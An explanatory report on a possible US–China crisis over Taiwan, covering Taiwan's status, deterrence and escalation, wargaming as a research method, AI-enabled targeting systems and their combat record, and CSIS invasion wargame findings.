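# AI-enabled targeting and escalation in wargames of a US–China crisis over Taiwan

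## What would a crisis over Taiwan involve, and what is a wargame?

Taiwan is a self-governing island democracy that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory and that the United States supplies with weapons. A Chinese attempt to take the island could lead to war between China and the United States, both of which have nuclear weapons. Researchers and armed forces use wargames to study how such a crisis might unfold. In a wargame, people make decisions in an invented conflict, under rules, and face the consequences. Some recent games also give players an artificial intelligence (AI) system that selects targets or fires on them, to see how people use it and what happens when it makes a mistake.

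### Taiwan's status

The dispute comes from the Chinese civil war. Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 until its defeat in the Second World War in 1945, when the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over the island. In 1949 the Communists won the civil war and founded the People's Republic in Beijing, and the defeated government retreated to Taiwan. The ruling party there, the Kuomintang (KMT), kept the island under martial law until 1987. Taiwan, which still calls itself the Republic of China, is now a democracy of 23.3 million people and has elected its presidents directly since 1996, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress.

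Beijing holds to a "one-China principle", under which there is one China, Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and the government in Beijing is its only legal government. Xi Jinping, China's leader, says he will strive for peaceful reunification but "will never promise to renounce the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* distinguishes Washington's one-China policy from Beijing's one-China principle. When the United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing on 1 January 1979, it "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but did not endorse it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the United States still regards the island's final status as undetermined. It also gave up its defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which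 the United States provides Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself and maintains its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The Act leaves open whether American troops would fight, which is known as strategic ambiguity. In 1982 President Reagan added the Six Assurances, one of which is that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing in advance about arms sales.

So a president would decide during the crisis whether to fight. When Xi met Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he asked him whether the United States would. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he had refused to answer and that he alone knew what he would do, according to insider.gr's *Τραμπ*, a Greek news report.

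### From patrols to invasion

China already puts pressure on Taiwan almost every day. Its aircraft fly into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, an area larger than the island's own airspace where Taiwan's military tracks approaching planes. Many also cross the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese coast guard sails into restricted waters around Kinmen, a Taiwan-controlled group of islands near the mainland. Strategists call this grey-zone activity, meaning coercion short of armed attack.

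A quarantine would go further. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, uses the word for an operation in which law enforcement agencies, backed by the military, take control of traffic in and out of Taiwan. In one of its scenarios, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" that take effect 48 hours later. Every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan has to file a declaration with the Chinese authorities. Coast guard crews may board ships that don't, and companies that break the rules risk fines or the loss of the Chinese market. Beijing never calls this a quarantine, and it may not have to stop many ships, since the threat alone could make most shipping companies comply.

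A quarantine of Taiwan enforced through customs inspections would be hard to counter with military force. When CSIS surveyed experts, only 13 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Taiwanese were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine. Those figures count only the most confident answer available, but the experts were also more doubtful that it would intervene in a quarantine than in a blockade or an invasion. Parts of this scenario have already happened. The Jamestown Foundation's *Quasi-Quarantine Operations Held East of Taiwan* describes Chinese coast guard and maritime patrol ships broadcasting instructions to merchant and fishing vessels east of the island and demanding information about their voyages.

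In a blockade, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would lead the operation and cut off most traffic to Taiwan, which other governments would see as an act of war. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* reports that experts surveyed in 2023 thought a blockade with heavy use of force was slightly more likely than an invasion over the following five years. The difference probably reflects a belief that the PLA could not yet invade successfully, and that belief may become outdated.

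An invasion would mean landing an army across the strait under fire. In *Defending Taiwan*, Freymann (2026), a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, calls it the most complex military operation in history. He argues that China could not fully prepare for one in secret, so weeks of brinkmanship would come first. Beijing might also mobilise as a full or partial bluff, keeping the option of standing down if Taipei or Washington gave way. Freymann considers a grey-zone crisis of this kind more dangerous than an outright invasion. Before any shots were fired, Washington would have to choose between letting Beijing gain control of Taiwan and accepting a huge economic shock along with the risk of general war.

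### The situation in late 2026

In late December 2025, China held Justice Mission 2025, two days of drills in which ships and aircraft practised blocking Taiwan's main sea and air routes. A rocket artillery unit fired into the contiguous zone, which extends 24 nautical miles from the island's coast. Military Times' *Chinese drill near Taiwan seen as test run for blockade* (2026) reports that the drills came closer to Taiwan than any previous ones. China's military, the PLA, held at least one such encirclement exercise each year from 2022 to 2025. By mid-October 2026 it had held none that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears* (2026).

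In early November, China then held a large exercise without naming or announcing it. A senior Taiwanese security official said that China had at one point massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region, a larger deployment than Justice Mission, and had simulated attacks on other militaries and on cities. This account comes from a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). The figure of 100 comes only from Taiwan, whose official spoke anonymously, and Beijing describes its aircraft carrier's voyage in those waters as routine. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that the silence looked deliberate, a way to pressure Taiwan without a diplomatic backlash.

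The daily counts from Taiwan's defence ministry are more mixed. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), a monthly review from George Mason University, adds them up to 294 Chinese military flights in November, including 49 on 2 November alone. That was the most in any month of 2026, but well below the 402 flights in November 2025. An average of 7.67 Chinese navy ships a day operated near the island, also the highest monthly figure of 2026. (The figure of 100 covers a much wider area and includes the coast guard.) On 28 November, the day of Taiwan's local elections, the ministry counted no aircraft.

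The ruling Democratic Progressive Party did well in those elections. Beijing regards the party's leader, President Lai Ching-te, as a champion of independence. The party now governs 10 of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties, up from five. In *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, Ha (2026) judges that this improves its chances in the 2028 national elections. The KMT, which favours engagement with Beijing, kept Taipei and New Taipei.

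Meanwhile, war with Iran has drawn American warships away from the western Pacific. The United States has been fighting Iran since 28 February 2026 and maintains a naval blockade of the country. In August the carrier USS George Washington sailed for the Middle East, which left the western Pacific without an American carrier, according to Arab News' *Iran war stretches US Navy as last aircraft carrier leaves Asia* (2026). The ship returned to the Asia-Pacific in November. Two other carriers and more than a dozen smaller warships stayed in the Middle East, according to the Associated Press' *US military returns to 2 aircraft carriers in the Middle East* (2026). Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, gave an unofficial estimate on the ChinaTalk podcast in September that about 40 percent of the navy's ships at sea were in the Middle East.

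Arms sales have also stalled. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced an $11 billion package, the largest ever for Taiwan. A further $14 billion package has been waiting since January 2026 for the president to send it formally to Congress. Trump said in May that he was holding it "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip" with Beijing. The Associated Press' *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (2026) reported that he had also discussed it with Xi, which analysts said may breach the Six Assurances. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress in June that policy on Taiwan had not changed. Asked about the package again on 4 December, Trump said only that a decision would come, according to *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定* from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

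Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings were cordial, and the two governments began to discuss human control over AI, but they settled nothing on Taiwan. Xi warned in May that the two countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled the issue badly, and in November he urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" to avoid "great turbulence", as ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reported.

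### Deterrence and escalation

Deterring an opponent means persuading it that an attack would not be worthwhile. Deterrence by denial does this by making the attack unlikely to succeed. For example, anti-ship missiles on Taiwan's coast could sink the landing fleet on its way across. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would hurt even if the attack succeeded, such as trade sanctions or strikes on the Chinese mainland. Many weapons can serve both purposes, so the terms describe how a threat is supposed to work rather than the type of weapon used.

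The distinction between punishment and denial matters over Taiwan because punishment may not be enough to deter Beijing. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has taught itself and its citizens to read history as a test of unity, in which a dynasty that tolerates a rival claimant loses its right to rule. On this view, threatening punishment may fail if Beijing comes to see waiting as a danger to its own survival. Freymann has a similar doubt about sanctions, which would need the help of third countries and years of support from voters at home. Beijing may bet on outlasting both. He still thinks that Xi is probably deterrable, since Xi has not tied himself to a date. Deterrence therefore depends on how Beijing compares an attack with going on as before. A leader who is able to wait has little reason to accept either heavy punishment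 or a high risk of failure. A leader who believes that time is running out may still fear a failed invasion more than punishment, because failure would leave Taiwan separate and the party humiliated. But denial requires forces near enough to act, and in 2026 many American forces were off Iran.

Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. It can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

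- **Deliberate escalation** is a step that one side takes in order to raise the pressure, knowing roughly how the other will read it. In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan to show its anger at a visit to the United States by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui.
- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from a deliberate act whose effect on the other side was not foreseen. The same crisis seen from Washington is an example. The Clinton administration had let Lee in to speak at Cornell University, where he had once studied, and by most accounts it did not expect missiles in reply.
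- **Accidental escalation** follows from an act that nobody intended, such as a misfire or a collision. In February 2024 an incident at sea near Kinmen cost lives on the Chinese side, and China's coast guard then began to patrol those waters more regularly, as CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard* describes.

The Kinmen case is mild and only partly accidental. Nobody planned the deaths, but officials in Beijing chose how to respond to them. After most accidents between armed forces, someone has to decide whether to believe the other side's explanation, whether to apologise and whether to retaliate. A wargame can put people in that position and record what they do.

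### What a wargame is

*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) treats wargames as a research method and distinguishes them from other methods. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, summarises the paper's definition in an interview there. A wargame has human players, rules, consequences for the players' decisions, and an immersive scenario. People filling in a questionnaire may also respond to an imagined crisis, but their answers don't affect what happens next. Wargame players usually have to debate a move with teammates before making it, and they then have to deal with its consequences.

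Schneider admits that practice is messier. She designs games to a stricter definition than the one she accepts for Hoover's archive of old games, which includes board games, video games and staff exercises that contain a game.

A campaign game simulates the fighting, generally on the assumption that war has already begun. Players move forces on a map and take losses, and the game can address questions such as whether a Chinese landing force gets ashore and how many ships each side loses on the way. A crisis game simulates the political and military decisions made at the edge of war. Players usually work in teams as senior officials, who read intelligence reports and choose among diplomatic, economic and military steps. Their choices may determine whether war breaks out. Crisis games are therefore a more direct way to study escalation, although a campaign game can show what commanders do once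 losses mount.

The Sigma games, which the US government ran from 1962 to 1967 on the conflict in Vietnam, show how a crisis game works. In the two games of 1964, a working group of generals, colonels and senior civilians met daily for two weeks and made recommendations to a smaller group of principals, including Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. A control team of regional and military experts decided the results of each move, such as how much damage the bombing did and how the American public reacted. Wargamers call this adjudication, and in other games it is done by a set of rules or a computer model. The players gradually increased the pressure on North Vietnam, and the control team judged that it achieved little. Schneider regards the games as a forecast of the real war, which the men who had played in them then helped to bring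 about. People tend to remember the games that came true, however, so this one may not be typical.

A computer simulation has no human players. Its programmers specify how each side behaves, and the computer can then run the conflict thousands of times with different starting conditions. This works well for studying missile stocks or the rate at which ships sink, but poorly for studying escalation. The programmers would have to know in advance how a frightened cabinet responds to the sinking of a destroyer, which is what the researcher wants to find out. A game in which software calculates the battle losses is still a wargame as long as people give the orders.

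Games with human players are slow and expensive to run, however, and Schneider says that most games in the US Department of Defense take place once, or once a year. A single session cannot show whether its outcome came from the situation or from the half dozen people who played. Academic researchers therefore repeat the same game with many groups. Schneider's first large series, on cyberattacks and the command of nuclear weapons, took three years and involved 580 players in about 115 teams. Schneider found that cyber operations led to escalation less through fear and uncertainty than through misplaced confidence. With that many teams, a researcher can also vary one detail of the scenario (a treatment) at random across teams and compare what they do.

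Scholars use wargames to study a Taiwan crisis because there is little relevant history. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China did not test its first nuclear weapon until 1964, and the two countries have not gone to war since. The Pentagon now estimates that China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States has more than 5,000. There is also no record of a Taiwan crisis in which an AI weapon killed the wrong people. Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors recommend games for subjects where events are rare or evidence is hard to observe. How well players represent real leaders is debatable, but a game at least produces decisions, and often a record of the arguments that led to them.

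## What does AI-enabled targeting do, and which systems could be used near Taiwan?

Armed forces use AI-enabled targeting to detect, identify or rank targets, or to choose and fire at them. The term covers both software that marks a lorry in a satellite picture and a drone that chooses its own target in flight. The software leaves far more of the decisions to people than the drone does.

### From detection to strike

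"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from detecting a target to striking it. American doctrine lists six (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), but five are enough here: find, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Finding a target means noticing that something is there. Satellites, drones, radars and radio receivers collect far more data than analysts can review, and finding was the first targeting job the Pentagon gave to AI on a large scale. Its Project Maven began in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. Such software learns from millions of labelled images, then marks anything in a new image that resembles a vehicle, a ship or a missile launcher.

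Identifying the object is harder. A program may tell a tank from a lorry on a clear day, but the image often doesn't show whose tank it is, and a barracks that has become a school can keep the same outline. The software therefore also depends on other records, such as intercepted signals and databases of known sites. If one of those is out of date, the error carries over into every later step.

Commanders then decide whether to attack, which targets to hit first and which weapons to use. AI can rank the targets, match each one with an aircraft or missile in range and draft the attack order. In principle, a person still judges whether the attack is lawful and worth its consequences.

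Firing needs relatively little AI, because guided missiles have steered themselves for decades. AI matters at this step when there is no time to ask a person, or no radio link to reach one. After the strike, software can compare before and after images to help commanders decide whether to attack again. A mistaken assessment could cause a needless second strike, or leave commanders believing that an enemy battery is gone when it still works.

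### How much the machine does alone

Decision-support systems find and propose targets, and people then order strikes, which separate weapons carry out. A human is "in the loop" if no weapon can fire until a person approves.

Ship defences have too little time for a person to approve each shot. A missile that skims the waves comes over a ship's radar horizon roughly 25 kilometres away. It then arrives in about a minute and a half if it flies just below the speed of sound, or about half a minute if it is supersonic. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and Taiwanese warships, can therefore search, track and fire automatically. Aegis, the combat system of American destroyers and some Japanese ones, also has an automatic mode, in which the crew sets criteria in advance and the ship launches interceptors at whatever meets them. A sailor watches and can stop the firing, so the human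 is on the loop. Both systems date from the Cold War and run mostly on fixed rules rather than machine learning. The Hoover Institution's game gives its players a fictional AI-enabled system for the same job.

Some drones select their targets in flight. The oldest kind attacks radars. It circles over an area until a radar switches on, then dives at it. Israel's Harpy has worked this way since the 1990s. China bought the Harpy, and Taiwan developed a similar drone, the Chien Hsiang. Newer designs use cameras and image recognition, so they can also attack things that emit no signal. When such a drone flies without a radio link, its operators can't stop it, so the human is out of the loop, although people chose the area, time and type of target beforehand.

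The same weapon can often operate at more than one of these levels. An Aegis crew, for example, can insist on approving every shot or can allow automatic fire. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a human in the loop, so an automatic ship defence can comply. Even when a person has to approve each strike, they may check very little, because people tend to trust a machine's suggestion over their own doubts (automation bias).

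### American systems

The main American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System. The software company Palantir built it for Project Maven after Google, the original partner, withdrew in 2018 over employee protests. Maven combines data from more than 150 sources. On its screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool proposes an aircraft and a munition for each target. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* cites an American admiral's statement of March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. About 20 people using Maven in an army corps reportedly matched the output of the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war.

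Those figures measure speed, and the published figures on accuracy are older and less favorable. According to Air Force Times, an American military newspaper, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Performance in those conditions may matter more than the average in the Taiwan Strait, which has typhoons in summer and strong monsoon winds in winter. However, Maven has changed a good deal since 2024, and radar works through cloud.

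In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. His letter also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office, Reuters reported in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel used the system by September. The head of the AI office told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that it had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Every American regional command has Maven, including the one that would fight over Taiwan. A flaw in Maven or its data could therefore affect many headquarters at once, and staff would have fewer older systems to check its output against.

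The AI inside Maven is changing too. During the war with Iran, the system used Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic over safety guardrails since before the war, and by late March it had declared the company a supply chain risk. By September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's behavior in the Iran war may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in a later crisis.

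American commanders want large numbers of drones for the Taiwan Strait. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and make the lives of Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month". That month would give the United States time to bring up everything else. The aim is deterrence by denial, with cheap drones in the air, on the surface and under water attacking the invasion fleet before it could land an army. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger*, which quotes Paparo, argues that undersea drones could play an important part if AI let them operate alone while submerged, because radio contact would reveal their position. The plan would therefore need at least some weapons that can search for ships without human supervision.

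Replicator was supposed to supply drones of this kind. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the programme in August 2023 and promised thousands of drones within two years. Press reports at the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds, and the Pentagon kept some types and quantities secret. The Switchblade 600, one of the types it did name, is a small flying munition that an operator guides by camera, so even a successful Replicator would not have supplied thousands of weapons that choose their own targets.

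A new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work in 2025. In the autumn of 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Money is less of an obstacle than it was. The 2026 defence budget contains $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, including $9.4 billion for unmanned aircraft and $1.7 billion for unmanned vessels. But these figures do not show how many drones are within reach of Taiwan, and short-range drones would have to be on the island or close to it before the fighting started.

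### Chinese systems and doctrine

Chinese military writers describe modernisation as a progression from mechanised to "informatized" and then "intelligentized" warfare. Informatized forces share data through networks of sensors, and intelligentized forces would add AI to weapons, planning and command. The writers describe war as a contest between whole networks, in which each side tries to find and break the points on which the other's network depends. AI-enabled targeting suits this approach because it could find those points quickly.

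Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of the PLA's public procurement requests issued over three years and found tests of AI for unmanned vehicles, ship tracking and target acquisition on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A Reuters review of patents, research papers and purchasing records, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), also found work on autonomous target recognition. Procurement requests and patents show what an army wants, but the extent to which China has deployed such weapons is a state secret.

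Claims about performance mostly come from the developers. DataExa, a company in Xiamen, sells the PLA a language model called Tianji. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that a PLA joint command centre used Tianji to cut the sequence of threat assessment, target allocation and damage assessment to 8 seconds. The figure seems to come from DataExa's own material. It can only refer to computing time, because most missiles fly for longer than that.

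The PLA's official newspaper is more cautious than the sellers. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles by keyword. The number that explicitly left the final decision or the responsibility for it with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share containing this assurance grew slightly, from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a human can bear the responsibility of war.

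This commitment is weaker than it may sound. The PLA Daily also describes humans in, on and out of the loop, and accepts that commanders may delegate limited autonomy if they keep the authority to intervene. That would allow a ship defence system that fires by itself under supervision. Lim also warns that the articles establish the official position, not officers' private beliefs. Nor can they show how the PLA configures its weapons.

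The official position may also be under pressure. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two leaders of its high command with substantial operational experience. The Georgetown researchers think the leadership may look to AI to make up for an officer corps it does not trust. Lim doubts this would work, because frightened officers may inflate their readiness reports, which decision-support software would then take in. Lim says targeting systems are less exposed to this problem because they learn mainly from sensors. Enthusiasm for AI is also growing. In April 2026 a PLA Daily commentary, which Liu (2026) described in the South China Morning Post, called the Iran war a "turning point". The commentary argued that it was the first war in which AI had served the whole cycle from intelligence to assessment, and that the PLA should speed up.

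A commercial video gives a rare view of how Chinese software might plan an attack on Taiwan. BladeAI, a start-up in Shaanxi province, put it on its website in September 2026, where Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations found it. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported on it in early December. The video lasts under three minutes and shows a nine-phase plan for a 48-hour air and sea blockade. No army lands in the simulation, although press coverage spoke of capturing the island. According to NDTV Profit's *48 Hours To Capture Taiwan*, the program assesses Taiwan's forces and the weather, ranks the island's most valuable military assets and assigns Chinese weapons to them. After 24 simulated hours, it counts the losses on both sides. It then offers a conservative, an aggressive and a balanced plan, and recommends the balanced one.

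BladeAI had earlier advertised the sale of its target-identification module to a PLA academy, but has since deleted the reference. A sale to an academy suggests that the module might be used in teaching, though a company's advertisement is weak evidence of what the PLA plans. Meia Nouwens, a specialist on China's armed forces at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, told The Telegraph that such academies educate officers and also develop doctrine. She was not very surprised by the video, since Western armed forces use simulations too.

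The simulation's omissions are more interesting for the study of escalation. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of the Telegraph story, Weber pointed out that the simulation leaves out cyber operations and possible intervention by Japan or the United States. An officer who relied on it would get an estimate of Taiwan's losses but no estimate of the risk of a wider war.

### The record in combat

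Ukraine has the most relevant experience of flying drones under heavy jamming. On some drones there, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers for the last stretch, so a jammer near the target no longer stops the attack. The Ukrainian companies that Air Force Times interviewed considered the danger of hitting the wrong people too great to leave the final strike to software. Their caution is more telling because they sell to an army that is short of soldiers and badly wants automation. Matviyuk of Aero Center, a Ukrainian manufacturer, also told the newspaper that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because most are camouflaged.

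Israel has used AI in Gaza to target people as well as objects. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an account of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it rated Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. The army had reportedly checked several hundred of these names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. At that error rate, about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 would be wrongly marked. Some officers spent around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

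The Israeli army denies much of this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says analysts examine every target independently. The error rate comes from anonymous officers and depends on how close a connection to an armed group counts as membership. Even so, it shows that a fairly accurate system can do a lot of harm, because an error rate that sounds tolerable for one decision produces thousands of mistakes across a long list of targets.

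The American campaign against Iran in 2026 used AI-enabled targeting on a larger scale. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped produce and rank them. On that first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

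The school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls now separated it from the base, and satellite images showed a playground. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes these events and stresses that no reporting shows an AI deciding by itself to attack the school.

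Accounts of AI's role in the school strike in Iran have changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said the fault lay with people. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed over-reliance on AI, along with faulty intelligence and old images. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and no evidence has emerged that its software malfunctioned. Officials also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and an order for an overwhelming opening attack that left less time to check targets.

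CNN's sources described the warnings differently, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly flagged old intelligence for rechecking, and that people ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency". Both versions could be true if the alerts appeared in one tool while staff were relying on another. But they suggest different remedies, because better software might help staff who wrongly expect a warning but would do little for those who dismiss the warnings they get.

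Claude's role is also unclear. The New York Times (2026) reported that the model does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. However, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The full investigation might settle the matter. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and it had apparently not appeared by early December. On present evidence, the most likely explanation for the strike is that an old error entered a very fast process in which people assumed that someone, or some program, had already checked.

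### How a war between equals would differ

In Gaza and Iran the attackers controlled most of the sky, and their own networks kept working. Neither the United States nor China could count on those conditions near Taiwan. Maven depends on satellites, data links and computers, and Chinese doctrine treats those as targets. Chinese researchers have simulated using drones with jammers to cut off Starlink, the American satellite internet service, over Taiwan. The OECD's *China Simulates AI-Enabled Drone Swarm to Jam Starlink in Taiwan Conflict Scenario* (2025), an entry in a database of AI hazards, links to a Taiwanese report that about a thousand drones would be needed.

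Jamming also affects how much control people keep. A drone that loses its link can return, crash or carry on alone, and a commander who expects to lose the link has to choose among these before launch. The PLA is also preparing its command software for jamming. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, PLA researchers tested a decision-support program in a simulated landing with simulated jamming. They found that it sped up decisions by 43 percent and still recalled important data with over 90 percent accuracy under jamming. The comparison group was only five officers.

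Deception would be a bigger problem than it was in Iran, because a capable opponent can build decoys, transmit false signals and learn which shapes the other side's software detects. Ships in open water have no tree cover, so they would be easier to find than targets in Ukraine. Identifying them may be harder, because the Strait is a busy shipping route. In a quarantine, the Chinese vessels at the front would belong to the coast guard, and merchant ships would surround them. The PLA also practises moving troops on civilian ferries, and software that correctly identifies a ferry would still not show whether it carries soldiers.

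Both sides would also be using software that had never been used against the other's forces. American systems have recent combat data, but it comes from a war against Iran, whose forces are weaker. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has to train its systems on data from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. Each side's AI would be interpreting the movements of forces that the other side's AI had helped to direct, and no data from past wars can test how well it would do this. A mistaken American strike that killed Chinese civilians would also have different consequences from the strike on Minab, because Iran could not retaliate in kind, whereas China has nuclear weapons and hundreds of missiles in range of American bases.

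## What have wargames of a war over Taiwan found about deterrence?

The best-known public wargames of a war over Taiwan come from CSIS, which published one in 2023 on an invasion, one in 2024 on nuclear weapons and one in 2025 on a blockade. Its researchers have played more than 70 games in all. All of them start after Beijing has decided to use force, so they can't show whether Beijing would be deterred. But they do give evidence on how likely an attack is to fail, which deterrence by denial depends on. They also show what players do when their attack is failing, which is when the war is most dangerous.

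### The invasion game

The 2023 game is a campaign game set in 2026. In each of its 24 runs, players moved squadrons of aircraft, groups of ships and submarines around a map of the western Pacific, and battalions around a map of Taiwan. Each turn represented three and a half days, and most runs covered about three weeks of fighting.

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) used written rules to decide the results of players' moves, which left little to an umpire's opinion. Its estimate of how many soldiers China could land drew on the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. Other rules, such as the number of ballistic missiles needed to cover an airfield, came from data on weapons.

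The designers gave each ship-launched interceptor a 70 percent chance of stopping an incoming missile, and ships fired two at each one. Both would miss 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so this layer stopped 91 percent of missiles. With other defences and occasional breakdowns included, about 6 percent of subsonic missiles hit their target. The real rate has been much higher. Of 124 missiles fired since 1967 at warships that were alert and defended themselves, 34 hit, or 27 percent. The designers therefore also ran games in which a quarter of the missiles got through. Both fleets suffered, but China's suffered more because it had far more ships within range. By the same logic, AI-enabled ship defences that worked well for both sides might help the invader more than the defender.

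The designers, rather than the players, made the big political decisions. In the base scenario, which used the assumptions the designers thought most likely, Taiwan resists, the United States fights from the first day, and Japan lets American aircraft fly from US bases on its territory but joins the war only if China attacks it. The designers usually changed several of these assumptions at once between games, because they calculated that changing them one at a time would take more than 33.5 million games. The 24 games they ran cannot separate the effects cleanly, so their ranking of which assumptions matter most rests partly on judgement.

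The designers also allowed only weapons that a country had already demonstrated or had firm plans to field by 2026. Players had imaginative ideas for cyberattacks and new systems but could not use any that did not meet this standard. The designers' table of major assumptions covers missiles, fighters, cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons, and has no entry for drones or AI.

### When the defence held

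China always got troops ashore, but in the base scenario it could not keep them supplied. Its opening bombardment destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. American aircraft and submarines, Japanese submarines and Taiwanese shore batteries then sank at least 90 percent of the Chinese landing fleet. In two of the three base games, the Chinese troops ran out of supplies within 10 days. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it. On average, about 30,000 Chinese soldiers were still on the island when play ended, supplied only by airdrops and helicopters.

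Most of the other games used assumptions that favoured China. (Cancian and his co-authors count 18 of these in one place and 19 in another, and neither fits a total of 24.) China did not clearly succeed in any of them. It was clearly defeated in three, and most of the rest ended in stalemate, more often leaning against China than in its favour. Two other games used assumptions that favoured the defenders, and China lost both within about a week.

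The defenders paid heavily even when they won. These are the average losses that Cancian and colleagues report:

| Assumptions | US aircraft | US ships | Japanese aircraft | Japanese ships | Chinese aircraft | Chinese ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely (base) | 270 | 17 | 112 | 26 | 155 | 138 |
| Favouring China | 484 | 14 | 161 | 14 | 327 | 113 |
| Favouring the defenders | 200 | 8 | 90 | 16 | 18 | 129 |

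The United States lost two aircraft carriers in every base game. About 90 percent of allied aircraft losses happened on the ground, under missile attack, so the quality of American pilots and fighters hardly mattered. Taiwan lost its whole navy. China suffered about 7,000 casualties in the ground fighting and lost another 15,000 soldiers at sea, roughly half of whom died. Most of the Chinese survivors on the island would probably have become prisoners.

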